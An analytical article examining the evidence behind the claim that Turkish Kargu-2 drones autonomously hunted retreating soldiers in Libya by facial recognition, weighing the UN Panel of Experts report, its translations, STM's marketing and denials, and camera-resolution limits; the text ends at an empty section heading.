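# The claim that the Kargu-2 drone hunted people in Libya by facial recognition

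## The claim and the background needed to judge it

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned defence company STM, is a quadcopter of about 7 kg that dives at a target and explodes. In spring 2021 news outlets reported a new use of the drone in the Libyan civil war in 2020. The strongest version of the claim is that Kargu-2s hunted down retreating soldiers, picked them out by recognising their faces, and killed them, with no human operator choosing the victims.

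The claim that the drone hunted people comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which named the Kargu-2 as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that had engaged retreating troops. The claim about facial recognition comes from the drone's manufacturer, STM, which had advertised the feature since 2019. The UN passage on which the story rests does not mention faces, so it does not support that part of the claim.

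The claim is really five claims:

1. Kargu-2s were in Libya.
2. Someone used them against people.
3. The drones chose their targets without an operator.
4. They did so by recognising faces.
5. Someone died as a result.

A reader can accept the first of these and doubt all the others, because each needs its own kind of evidence. Identifiable wreckage would be strong evidence that the drones were in Libya, but it would show very little about who or what picked the target. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told the technology site The Verge in June 2021 that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". (*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Rešlová), a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, reprints much of that article.) To establish who or what picked the target, an investigator would need the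 drone's settings, its logs or the word of the people who launched it. To establish that the drone used facial recognition, the investigator would also need the recognition software and the stored photographs it was matching against.

### The war

On 4 April 2019, armed groups under Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). By the end of that year the attack had stalled. Haftar's forces held the roads into the city and had the advantage in the air, with fighter jets, attack helicopters and armed drones. The GNA forces held the built-up areas of Tripoli and Misratah. They flew Turkish Bayraktar TB-2 drones, which are much larger than the Kargu-2, but Haftar's forces easily shot them down with an air defence system from the United Arab Emirates.

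Turkey changed that after signing a security and military cooperation agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019. It soon sent frigates, air defence missiles and anti-aircraft guns. Early in 2020 these cancelled Haftar's advantage in the air, and Turkey could then bring weapons and military advisers through western Libya's ports and airports unchallenged. The GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced a counter-offensive, Operation Peace Storm, on 27 March 2020. (Elsewhere in its report the Panel of Experts gives 23 March as the start.) GNA forces retook the western coast in April. Haftar's forces gave up the Watiyah air base on 18 May and had left the Tripoli area by early June. By July the front had moved to Sirte and Jufrah in central Libya, and in October the two sides signed a ceasefire.

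The hunt allegedly took place during that retreat. Besides the Kargu-2, the GNA forces were firing at Haftar's men with 155 mm howitzers, rocket launchers and the TB-2s. Any of these weapons could have burnt out a truck beside the road or killed a person found next to it.

### What the Panel of Experts was for

In 2011 the UN Security Council banned the transfer of arms into or out of Libya and set up a panel of independent investigators to report on breaches of its sanctions. Six experts signed the panel's report of 8 March 2021, which runs to 548 pages and covers October 2019 to January 2021. Only part of it concerns weapons, because the panel also had to monitor frozen assets, travel bans, illicit oil exports and human rights abuses.

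On weapons, the Panel's job was to establish who had sent what to whom. Bringing a Kargu-2 into Libya breaches the embargo whether an operator later steers it by hand or lets software pick the target, and testing weapon software was not part of the task. The experts worked from satellite images, shipping and flight records, photographs, confidential sources and social media posts that they could corroborate elsewhere. This evidence is useful for tracing arms shipments but poorly suited to establishing what a drone's software did in the last thirty seconds of a flight.

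Pandemic restrictions on travel also made the Panel's work harder, and its visit to Libya came in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. Turkey could have explained how its drones worked and who flew them, but it either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail.

### Loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting it. The standard example of the type is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air defences. A crew on the ground fires it into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for signals from air defence radars. When it detects one, it dives at the source. Radar crews switch their sets off to hide, but a Harpy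 can still be overhead when they switch them on again.

The Harpy chooses which radar to attack without an operator. It has also appeared in the Libyan war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed one, which it identified on 6 April 2020, among the transfers to GNA forces in breach of the arms embargo. The Kargu-2 was therefore hardly the first candidate for a weapon that finds its own target, even in Libya, but a weapon of this kind that looks for people would be new.

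The term "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS) commonly means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy fits that definition, but so does a land mine, as The Verge pointed out. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* counts mines among weapons with autonomous functions. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that some people call loitering munitions LAWS and others just call them loitering munitions. He said this was because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades.

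Governments have also had difficulty agreeing on a definition. The US Department of Defense has one for its own use, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that it depends on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the machine is. There was no internationally agreed definition when the Panel wrote its report in 2021, and Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements between states.

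On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus, as its chair later confirmed in a United Nations transcript. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but does not legally define them. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the description a first step towards treaty talks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair called the description a "working characterization", and Turkey put on record that it regards the text as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the convention's member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

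Two of the chair's explanations are relevant to Libya, though they came six years too late to guide the Panel. One is that the description depends on what a system can do. A Kargu-2 with the right software could therefore count as a LAWS even if a soldier steered it by hand from launch to impact, and nobody could tell from the label how it had been used.

The other concerns what the humans decide beforehand. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if they give it only a category of targets and it finds its own targets within that category. The chair distinguished this from a specific group that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation. "Attack any military truck on this road" gives the weapon a category, while "attack that convoy" seems to give it a specific group. A commander chasing a retreating army might give either order.

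### Tracking, classifying and recognising

Camera software can do three different jobs, and much of the confusion about the Kargu-2 comes from treating them as one. Suppose a drone circles above a road where a soldier stands beside a truck.

Target tracking means keeping a chosen object in view and steering towards it. An operator watching the video taps on the soldier. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, searches for the best match near the same spot in the next frame, and repeats this many times a second. The autopilot uses the position of each match to steer. The software doesn't need to identify the object, so it could follow the truck or an animal in the same way. Once the operator has chosen the target, the software also doesn't need the data link, the radio connection that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. A drone can therefore strike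 a target that a human picked even after its link is cut.

Object classification means deciding what kind of thing is in an image. The software draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a score, perhaps "person, 91%" for the soldier and "truck, 97%" for the vehicle. Developers need many example images that people have labelled to build the model, and the drone needs a processor fast enough to run it in flight. The labels can be narrower, such as "person with rifle", if the examples exist, but they still describe a kind of thing. The label "person" does not indicate which army the soldier belongs to or whether he is trying to surrender, and Kallenborn warned that such software might mistake a child for a soldier.

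Facial recognition means establishing who someone is. The software finds a face in the image, converts it to a list of numbers, and compares that list with lists made from stored photographs. If one is close enough, the software returns a name or a file number. Unlike classification, this requires a photograph of the particular soldier, which somebody must have obtained and loaded beforehand.

The second is a good view of his face. If a man 1.75 m tall fills 60 pixels from head to foot, each pixel covers about 3 cm, and his face is about five pixels wide. That can be enough to label him a person, but five pixels across the face are too few to tell him from someone else. A zoom lens with ten times the magnification makes the face about 50 pixels wide, which may be enough if he looks towards the camera and isn't wearing a scarf or goggles. But the camera then covers only a small piece of the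 road, so it has to be pointed at the right place.

An autonomous attack on people does not require facial recognition. Before launch, someone gives the drone an area and an instruction to attack anything it labels a person. The drone flies there and classifies what its camera sees. When a "person" score passes some threshold, the tracking software locks on and the drone dives. No operator has chosen that particular person, no data link is necessary, and the drone has no information about who the person is. The ICRC described autonomous weapons similarly in an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints. It said that the environment triggers the weapon on the basis of a "target profile", a generalised picture of a type of target. A drone could also use facial recognition without attacking autonomously, by matching a face, sending the result to an operator and waiting for permission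 to strike.

Facial recognition is an odd way to hunt a retreating army. It makes sense for finding one commander whose photograph is on file. But many of the men at the front of Haftar's Tripoli campaign were Sudanese fighters, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, and there were Syrians on both sides. The GNA forces or their Turkish advisers would have needed a photograph of each man to pick him out by face. A drone that could tell a person from a truck would have been enough to attack them as a group.

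## What the UN report says and what it rests on

The story that drones hunted people on their own comes from two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). Both sentences are near the end of paragraph 63, a long account of the GNA offensive that also covers frigates, howitzers and rocket launchers. The Panel returned to the subject briefly in paragraph 64.

The paragraphs are background, since they belong to a passage about how breaches of the arms embargo had changed the war. The Panel usually wrote "the Panel finds" when it reached a formal conclusion, such as that a ship's owner or a government had broken the embargo. It did not use that phrase about anything the drones did on the battlefield.

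### The wording of paragraph 63

The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It named two kinds of attacker, joined by "or": unmanned combat aerial vehicles, which are larger armed drones like the TB-2, and lethal autonomous weapons systems. It used the words "such as" to introduce the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons, then added "other loitering munitions" at the end of the sentence.

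The report applies "hunted down", the phrase that made the story famous, to the TB-2 as well as the Kargu-2. A human crew flies the TB-2 and fires its missiles, so the phrase describes what happened to Haftar's men, not how any machine chose them. "Engaged" is a military word for attacked, and an attack can miss. "Remotely", if anything, suggests an operator at a distance, although the Panel also used "remote" for air attacks in general.

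The "or" matters more, because the sentence would still be true if TB-2s had carried out every one of these attacks. The Panel probably believed that both kinds of weapon attacked retreating troops, since it wrote in paragraph 64 that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from the armed drones "and" the lethal autonomous weapons. But neither paragraph shows which weapon made which attack.

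"Such as" makes the Kargu-2 one example of a class, and it was not the only loitering munition in Libya. Besides the Harpy, there was the Warmate, which appears in the French version of the report, *Rapport final du Groupe d'experts sur la Libye* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021). The Panel identified a Warmate on 14 April 2020 but did not establish who had supplied it or who was using it. It is unclear whether the "other loitering munitions" are further examples of autonomous weapons or a separate category. The Chinese translation (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021) presents them as examples, while the punctuation in the Russian translation (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021) separates them. In its table of arms transfers and the title of the annex on the Kargu-2, the Panel called the drone simply a "loitering munition".

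In the next sentence, the Panel says that the weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and that this amounted to a "fire, forget and find" capability.

That doesn't necessarily mean the drones chose their own targets, since tracking software can follow a target that an operator has already picked. A drone that can attack without a data link may also still have one, and an operator may be watching the video and able to call off the dive.

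The word "find", however, is the best evidence in the passage for an autonomous attack, and anyone who dismisses the whole story has to account for it. Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" if it needs no help after launch, but normally someone has picked the target before firing it. Adding "find" implies that the weapon looks for its target once it is in the air.

"Programmed" could refer to how STM built the drones, in which case the Panel was describing a product, or to how somebody set them up for use in Libya, in which case it was reporting something about the war. The English sentence allows either reading, but it ends on the word "capability", which a weapon has whether or not anyone uses it.

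The French and Russian translations make stronger claims than the English original, which describes only a capability. The French version puts the weapons "really" in a self-guiding mode, and the Russian version describes the full use of autonomous guidance. The Chinese version keeps to a capability, as the English does.

### What the Panel left out

The Panel did not give the place or date of these attacks, the unit involved, the number of drones or the number of dead. It also did not describe how the drones selected their targets. Paragraphs 63 to 65 do not mention a camera on the Kargu-2, categories of target or faces.

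Elsewhere the Panel documented attacks in much more detail. For the air strike on the Tripoli Military Academy on 4 January 2020, it included a health ministry statement giving the toll as 30 dead and 33 wounded, and a technical report by Libyan military engineers. The engineers had collected fragments at the site and identified them as parts of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese laser-guided missile. The Panel also included the engineers' lists of the dead and injured students, with the names blacked out.

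The UN Panel of Experts on Libya also acknowledged the limits of its evidence. On the evening of 3 June 2020, explosions killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family, in or near their homes in Qasr bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli. The Panel had images that confirmed the explosions, but it wrote that the resolution was too low to establish the type of munition or where it had come from. This happened during the same retreat in which the Kargu-2 supposedly hunted people. If the experts could not identify the munition used in Qasr bin Ghashir, it is hard to see how they could have known what a drone's software was doing when it hit a truck, unless somebody told them.

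### "Significant casualties"

The phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 appears to refer to air defence systems, not people. After describing the harassment of retreating units, the Panel wrote that the armed drones and autonomous weapons were very effective against the Pantsir S-1 air defence systems that the United Arab Emirates had given Haftar's forces. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties".

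"These" most naturally refers to the Pantsir systems, which the Panel had just mentioned. The losses came even when "these" were working in a "passive electro-optical role", that is, following aircraft by camera with the radar off to avoid jamming. This makes the reading almost certain, because a soldier cannot work in that way. The next sentence is also about the Pantsir.

Still, "casualties" is an odd word for vehicles, and it has misled careful readers. The Verge's article, which Rešlová reprints, was one of the more sceptical pieces about the story, yet it applied the phrase to Haftar's forces. The UN's translators disagreed with each other. In the Russian version the Pantsirs took substantial damage, and in the Chinese version the system suffered heavy losses, but in the French version "these forces" lost a large number of fighters. For that reading, the French translator had to switch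 from the forces to "these systems" halfway through the sentence.

People may still have died, since some of the Pantsir crews were probably inside when the drones struck. But the Panel gave no death toll, and it attributed the losses to armed drones and autonomous weapons together.

The autonomous weapons in that sentence may not have been Kargu-2s. They could have been Harpies, which attack air defence radars. But a Harpy cannot home in on a Pantsir whose radar is off, so some weapon with a camera must account for those losses. Both the TB-2 and the Kargu-2 have cameras.

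### The missing date

Many accounts place the attack in March 2020. An article on the French defence site Theatrum Belli, *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* ("Did an autonomous suicide drone kill on its own initiative in Libya"), summarises the news in its opening lines as a killing on 27 March 2020.

That date, given in paragraph 63, is the day Prime Minister Serraj announced the offensive. The Panel described the attacks on convoys and retreating troops several sentences later, after the breakout from Tripoli. It introduced them with the word "subsequently" and gave no day or month.

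The Panel gives only one date for the Kargu-2 itself, 27 May 2020, in its table of arms transfers to GNA forces. That is two months after the announcement. Haftar's forces had already given up the Watiyah air base by then, and they left the Tripoli area about a week later. The column is headed "Date identified", so this is when the Panel recognised the drone, not when it arrived. Turkish weapons had been coming in by sea since January, and Kargu-2s may have been among them. A Kargu-2 attack in late March is therefore possible, but the Panel's report contains no evidence of one. From the text, any attack can be dated only to some time between the end of March and the summer.

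The same table has caused another confusion because one of its remarks, ">80 per cent confidence level based on wreckage imagery", can end up next to the Kargu-2 in text copied out of the English file. The layout of the French, Russian and Chinese versions shows that the remark belongs to the Anka, a larger Turkish armed drone that the Panel identified on 19 April. The remarks column for the Kargu-2 is empty. This reading fits paragraph 63, where the Panel wrote that GNA forces "probably" had the Anka.

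### Where the Panel got its information

The Panel cited its sources for the whole passage on how the war changed in a single footnote. It listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN's mission in Libya, its own continuing analysis, social media commentary, a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, and a Middle East Institute article on how Turkey won the war for Tripoli. Readers cannot tell which of these supports the sentence on data connectivity, which could have come from an officer who watched the drones being set up or from a social media user who had read STM's brochure.

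The Panel gave separate sources for some statements in paragraph 63, but not for the two sentences that gave rise to the story. It cited a news site for the start of the offensive and a confidential source for the sentence on Turkish jamming, which comes directly after the one on autonomous weapons.

The Panel undertook to rely on corroborated evidence and wrote that it had kept to the highest standard of proof achievable under the pandemic's travel restrictions. That is a reason to take paragraph 63 seriously as the view of six experienced investigators, but readers have nothing they can use to check its claim.

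The Panel also had little contact with Haftar's forces, the reported targets. It wrote that their official contact had answered none of its communications, although he joined a video conference on 8 May 2020. Individual soldiers may have talked in confidence. But the Panel's first direct engagement with Haftar's forces since July 2015 was a visit to Benghazi on 21 September 2021, according to its next report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2022). The visit took place more than six months after the Panel had published its earlier report.

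Paragraph 63 refers the reader to Annex 30 for the Kargu-2, a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition" (page 148 of the English version). There are similar infographics for the howitzer, the rocket launcher and the Harpy. The Panel explained that they give the details and evidence of the main embargo violations, so the Kargu-2 page is meant to support a finding that Turkey sent the drone to Libya, not to show how the drone chose its targets.

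The Panel could trace the howitzers along almost their entire route. It had written testimony from three crew members of the *Bana*, the ship that carried the guns from Turkey, and photographs the crew had taken on board that show the guns. The Panel cited no testimony from a drone operator, which is the testimony that would matter for paragraph 63.

The summary of the 2022 report does not mention the Kargu-2 or autonomous weapons, though the Panel wrote there that it had updated its list of the types of arms sent illegally to Libya. A footnote refers to two corrections to the 2021 report, so the exact wording of paragraph 63 is worth checking against them.

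### How specialists read the passage

The Verge interviewed Zachary Kallenborn and Jack McDonald for the same article, and they read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to pick targets in the attack. McDonald thought it sensible to say the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting.

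They are partly answering different questions. Kallenborn has a fair case about what the Panel believed. The Panel chose the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" when "loitering munitions" was available, added "find" to a stock phrase, and wrote that the weapons were harassing retreating troops. It probably would not have written this if it thought an operator had picked every target.

McDonald's caution fits the evidence better on the separate question of whether the Panel was right. To conclude from the passage that an autonomous attack took place, a reader has to assume that the Kargu-2 in particular took part, that its crew had switched on a mode in which it searched for targets, and that it then dived at something without an operator's approval. Each assumption is plausible, but the Panel did not state any of them about a specific attack.

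Other experts, according to The Verge, thought that even a confirmed attack would not be news. They objected that press reports had followed the Panel in failing to distinguish clearly between loitering munitions and autonomous weapons. The much older Harpy supports their view that such an attack would not be news, but it searches for radars rather than people, so Kallenborn's worry about software mistaking a child for a soldier does not apply to it. He cited a study in which changing one pixel completely changed an image recognition system's output.

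Elke Schwarz, who is affiliated with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Verge that people should ask what these systems do and how they do it, rather than argue over what to call them. For Libya, that would mean asking what the crew set the drone to do before launch and what it then did without their input.

### What could settle it

Wreckage, eyewitnesses or even a film of the dive would not help much, since a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode.

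The best evidence would be a log from the drone or its ground station showing when the link was up, which mode the drone was in, when it locked on to a target and whether the operator sent a command first. A Kargu-2 that works as intended destroys its memory along with the target, so investigators would need either a drone that failed to explode or the files on the operator's equipment. But if the crew had cut the link on purpose, the ground station's record would stop at that moment, though the mission plan might still show a search area and a type of target.

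An engineer who examined the software from a captured drone could see whether it was able to recognise people and whether it had a mode for attacking without an operator's approval. If the version used in Libya had no such mode, the story would be wrong. Finding the mode would still not show that anyone had used it.

The remaining sources are the operators and the Turkish officers who advised them. They would know their orders and how they set up the drones, and a mission file could support or contradict their account. But they have good reasons to keep quiet, since the drone's presence in Libya already broke the embargo. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the drone had attacked targets autonomously there.

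The UN Panel of Experts on Libya has had few chances to look for any of this. It reports that it travelled to Libya only once between March 2021 and April 2022. From October to February, the UN mission could not provide logistical support for another visit. The experts' visas ran out at the end of January 2022, Libya did not renew them, and a trip planned for March never took place.

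## What the manufacturer said before and after the report

The facial recognition part of the claim comes from a single interview. In September 2019 Murat İkinci, who then ran STM, told the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet that a squadron of 30 upgraded Kargus would join the Turkish army in 2020. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019) reported the interview in English on 12 September. According to that article, İkinci said all the drones in the squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition systems.

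Daily Sabah paraphrased İkinci on facial recognition, though it quoted him directly on other points, such as how one Kargu could take over the mission of another that had failed. The article gives no range for the system, mentions no test and does not explain whose faces it would look for. İkinci may have meant matching faces with stored photographs, or used the term loosely for software that can detect a person.

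Other details in the article are also hard to take literally. Daily Sabah quoted İkinci as saying that each drone weighs "less than 70 kilograms", which is probably a slip, since the drone weighs 7 kg. He gave the range as 15 km, while STM's later brochures give 10 km at most. Daily Sabah also wrote that the 30 drones could destroy a brigade and a warship, but their warheads would weigh only 42 kg in total, based on the 1.4 kg per warhead given in an STM brochure from June 2024.

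### How the remark grew

UAS Vision's *Turkish Army to Get Kamikaze Drones with Facial Recognition* repeated Daily Sabah's text and put its mention of facial recognition in the headline. In November 2019, Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio* went further, stating that the drones "use facial recognition to detect human targets" and could attack on their own once someone had entered the target's coordinates. It attributed this to a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation.

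According to Daily Sabah, İkinci said only that the drones had facial recognition. Biometric Update added that its purpose was to find people to attack. Its sentence also conflates facial recognition with flying to a set of coordinates, which doesn't require the drone to recognise anybody.

David Hambling, a technology journalist, went further in a Forbes article on 17 June 2020. According to Turkish Minute, he wrote that İkinci had told Hürriyet the Kargu had facial recognition, "suggesting it can seek out specific individuals". The inference is fair, but it was based on the same interview, which was by then nine months old.

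A day later, The War Zone published another detailed article on the drone, *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*. It covers the drone's cameras, warheads and control methods at length but does not mention faces.

In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, a survey of 24 such weapons, Watts and Bode (2023) were more cautious than the headlines. They wrote only that STM was "reportedly developing" facial recognition software for the Kargu-2. They cited Hürriyet, Forbes and a July 2021 Foreign Policy article, but Hambling's Forbes article relied on Hürriyet, so those two count as one source.

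### What STM promised

When STM presented the Kargu 2 at a trade fair in 2017, Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) reported that the drone could work in "autonomous or manual modes" and that its software could track, detect and classify targets, "i.e. vehicle, person, etc". This is object classification, and the article did not mention faces.

A few months after İkinci's interview, the Turkish government ordered 356 Kargu-2s. Daily Sabah reported that the new version had a better algorithm for detecting targets and could be aimed by coordinates or by camera, but did not mention faces. In June 2020 STM showed the state news agency Anadolu around its factory and put the resulting article, *AA TOURS STATE OF THE ART TURKISH UAV MAKER* (2020), on its website. The article praises the drone's "advanced machine vision" and describes exercises with swarms of up to 20 Kargus, but it does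 not mention faces either.

STM was much more open about autonomy. Before the UN report, according to Watts and Bode, it advertised both autonomous and manual modes, along with "deep learning algorithms". Aviation Week's *UN*, an article about the Panel's findings, noted that STM's website described an autonomous mode in which the drone used AI to identify a target. The trade site Airforce Technology went further, writing that soldiers could use the drone to destroy targets "without human intervention".

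STM's brochures refer to "target recognition", which in military usage normally means classifying objects, such as telling a tank from a lorry, rather than recognising faces. Watts and Bode could not find any technical specification for the system on the Kargu-2, so the types of object it can classify are unknown.

STM has offered buyers a choice of warheads and a sensor that homes in on radio signals, but its brochures since 2021 do not list facial recognition as a standard feature or an option. There is no known public test of facial recognition on a Kargu-2. Watts and Bode mention a July 2018 test of the drone at a munitions compound in Kırıkkale, but it was for precision strikes.

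The company knew about the idea of drones that hunt people by facial recognition. An article from its think tank, STM ThinkTech, opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which small drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them. The article's real-world example is Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage.

### How the operator controls the drone

In June 2020, nine months before the UN report, The War Zone described three ways to use a Kargu. An operator can fly it by hand, watching the video and directing it at a target, even a moving one. The operator can also enter coordinates and let the drone fly there by GPS, like a conventional missile. In the third mode, which The War Zone called semi-autonomous, the operator sends the drone to an area, where it detects and attacks targets on its own.

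In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator can still redirect the drone or call off the attack, but only while the control link holds. The link needs a line of sight and reaches about 10 km, and a hill, a building or a jammer could break it. The War Zone did not explain what the drone does if that happens. If it carries on with the attack, this mode comes close to the "fire, forget and find" capability in the UN report, but if it turns back or waits, it attacks only while an operator can stop it.

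Bode and Watts (2023) wrote in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that the operator of a small loitering munition such as the Kargu-2 normally uses the ground station to select a target and inspects it on the screen before the strike.

STM released a promotional video of the drone in April 2018. Watts and Bode report that STM presented the drone in it as "fire-and-forget" through the entry of coordinates. In that mode, a human picks the place and the drone performs the dive. But they also describe the drone using "real time target detection" software to identify a parked pick-up truck before attacking it. The video supports the idea that the Kargu-2 could find a vehicle, but it provides no evidence that the drone could recognize faces. It is also weak evidence that the drone could attack a vehicle without approval, since an operator who has sent a drone to a truck's coordinates has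 already chosen the truck.

### Whether the camera could recognise a face

A rough calculation shows how close the drone would have to get. STM's brochures give the camera's zoom but not its field of view, so the optics here are assumed: an image 1,920 pixels wide and a field of view of 6 degrees at full zoom. (With a tenfold zoom, that corresponds to about 55 degrees when the lens is at its widest, which is ordinary for a small camera.)

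At 100 m, such a camera covers a strip about 10.5 m wide (2 × 100 m × tan 3°). That is roughly 183 pixels per metre, so a face 16 cm wide spans about 29 pixels. At 500 m, the same face spans about 6 pixels.

The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, the international standard for video surveillance, sets 250 pixels per metre for identifying a person, or 40 pixels across the same face. The assumed camera reaches that level at about 73 m. The standard is a guide for people looking at a screen, and good software can sometimes identify a face from fewer pixels, but six are far too few.

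The real camera is probably worse, since STM's 2024 brochure lists a tenfold zoom and a 720p camera, whose image is normally 1,280 pixels wide. With the same 6-degree view, the face shrinks to about 20 pixels at 100 m and 4 at 500 m, and the drone has to come within 49 m to meet the standard. Army Recognition reported a thirtyfold zoom in 2017. If the drones in Libya had that lens, they could meet the standard from about 150 m, but the camera would then cover a strip of road only 5 m wide.

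Height makes facial recognition harder. A drone flying 50 m up is 50 m from a soldier only when it is directly above him, where it sees his helmet instead of his face. To see his face it has to come lower, where he can hear it and shoot at it. It could wait until the dive to identify him, but at 150 km/h, the maximum attack speed according to STM, it covers the last 49 m in little more than a second. At night the drone depends on its thermal camera, which has half as many pixels across as the daytime camera and records heat, so its pictures are a poor match for ordinary photographs.

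None of this rules out facial recognition from a drone. By 2023, engineers in Turkey had described a pair of drones that search a crowd for particular people using a face database. Recognition is harder at long range. In the early 2020s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding a programme called BRIAR to recognise people from far away and from the air. Its researchers combine the face with gait and body shape, because a distant face often shows too little detail on its own.

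A Kargu-2 with the right software and a stored photograph might therefore have recognised one known commander standing still in daylight a few dozen metres away. Attacking a retreating column requires neither a photograph nor such a close approach.

### The denials of 2021

Özgür Güleryüz (Watts and Bode call him Hakan) was running STM by the time the UN report became news. He gave his best-known denial to Nikkei Asia in June 2021. According to The EurAsian Times, he said that an attack requires "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the strike. He added that autonomous technology was advancing fast, "but we are not there yet", and that STM thought a human should be involved for ethical reasons.

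Güleryüz also gave Shephard Media a longer answer, which Watts and Bode quote. He said the drone's AI was "mostly" for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", and concluded that the Kargu-2 was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks". That conclusion does not follow, because a drone needs software that can tell a human from an animal in order to attack people without an operator. A rule in the software that it must wait for the operator to press the button would stop it, but a programmer can change such a rule. His list is more useful on whether the drone recognised faces. Asked what the AI did, he named kinds of object and did not mention identity, although by then he had every reason to leave it out.

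The other denial came from İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency (SSB). The agency is STM's majority shareholder, so he was not independent of the company. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him without naming the occasion. He said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, that they never attacked a target they could not determine with complete certainty, and that a human also controlled the flight to the target.

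But Demir conceded something that Güleryüz had denied: "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." In TurDef's rough English, this could mean either that Turkey had the capability ready or that it could build it. Either way, he defended the drone by citing the orders its users follow, while Güleryüz cited what the machine can do.

Demir's defence relied on the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel had described an offensive by GNA forces with Turkish support. His assurance applies only if Turkish soldiers, rather than Libyan crews, operated the drones. That would mean Turkey was fighting in Libya with a weapon it had sent there in breach of the embargo.

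In the remarks these outlets quoted, neither man denied that Kargu-2s had been in Libya. They also did not explain how they knew what had happened there, and they cited no logs, mission files or interviews with crews.

### How the sales material changed

STM then changed how it described the drone. On 21 July 2021, STM (2021) announced its first export of the Kargu, to a customer it did not name. As Watts and Bode quote the announcement, every mission took place "under the complete control of the human operators" and the drone's autonomy was for navigation only. A month earlier, Güleryüz had described a broader use of autonomy, mentioning that it also distinguished humans from animals and vehicles. Watts and Bode date the change in language to the UN report, and found that newer promotional material no longer referred to machine learning or to separate autonomous and manual modes.

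STM left some claims of autonomy in its marketing. In its August 2021 brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, the company wrote that the operator fully performs the strike, but still listed an "Automatic Target Recognition System". A few pages later it advertised the radio-homing sensor, which it said worked with the Kargu, and marked "Yes" for automatic target selection. A Kargu with that sensor would resemble a small Harpy, looking for radio transmitters rather than people. Even so, automatic target selection is hard to reconcile with the company's recent statement that the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation. STM also wrote in the brochure that the Kargu had proven itself in "domestic and international missions", but did not name the countries.

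In its 2026 material, STM still describes strikes as under human control but words its claims more carefully. Its current product page, *KARGU*, says the operator performs the strike, and no longer calls the target recognition system "automatic". A May 2026 brochure with the same title says the radio sensor finds targets autonomously but the drone attacks them under human control. The product page also says that Kargus in a swarm can use deep learning to detect, classify, recognise and track objects, and can divide targets among themselves, but neither document mentions faces.

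STM had obvious reasons for both versions. Autonomy helped to sell the drone before 2021, when the company was seeking its first foreign buyers. After the UN report, the same claim could put customers off and raise questions about the laws of war. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) was raising such questions by 10 June. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2023) listed damage to Türkiye's reputation among the risks of the country's success in the drone market. Sales do not seem to have suffered. Army Recognition (2025) reported that more than ten countries were using the Kargu, and Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reported a first contract with a European member of NATO.

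The company had reason to overstate the drone's autonomy at first and to understate it later, so the most credible statements are those that went against its interests at the time. They include Demir's concession and Güleryüz's remark that the software can pick out humans. These statements make it likely that the Kargu-2 had at least the main parts of a system for attacking people autonomously, whether or not STM had combined them by 2020.

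The same test counts against facial recognition. From 2017 to 2020, STM promoted the drone's deep learning, swarming and autonomous attack to potential buyers. A working facial recognition system would have been a strong selling point, but the only sign of one from those years is a paraphrased sentence in a newspaper interview. STM's silence about faces after March 2021 proves little, because a company accused of building killer robots would be unlikely to mention them.

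## How news coverage joined the two sources

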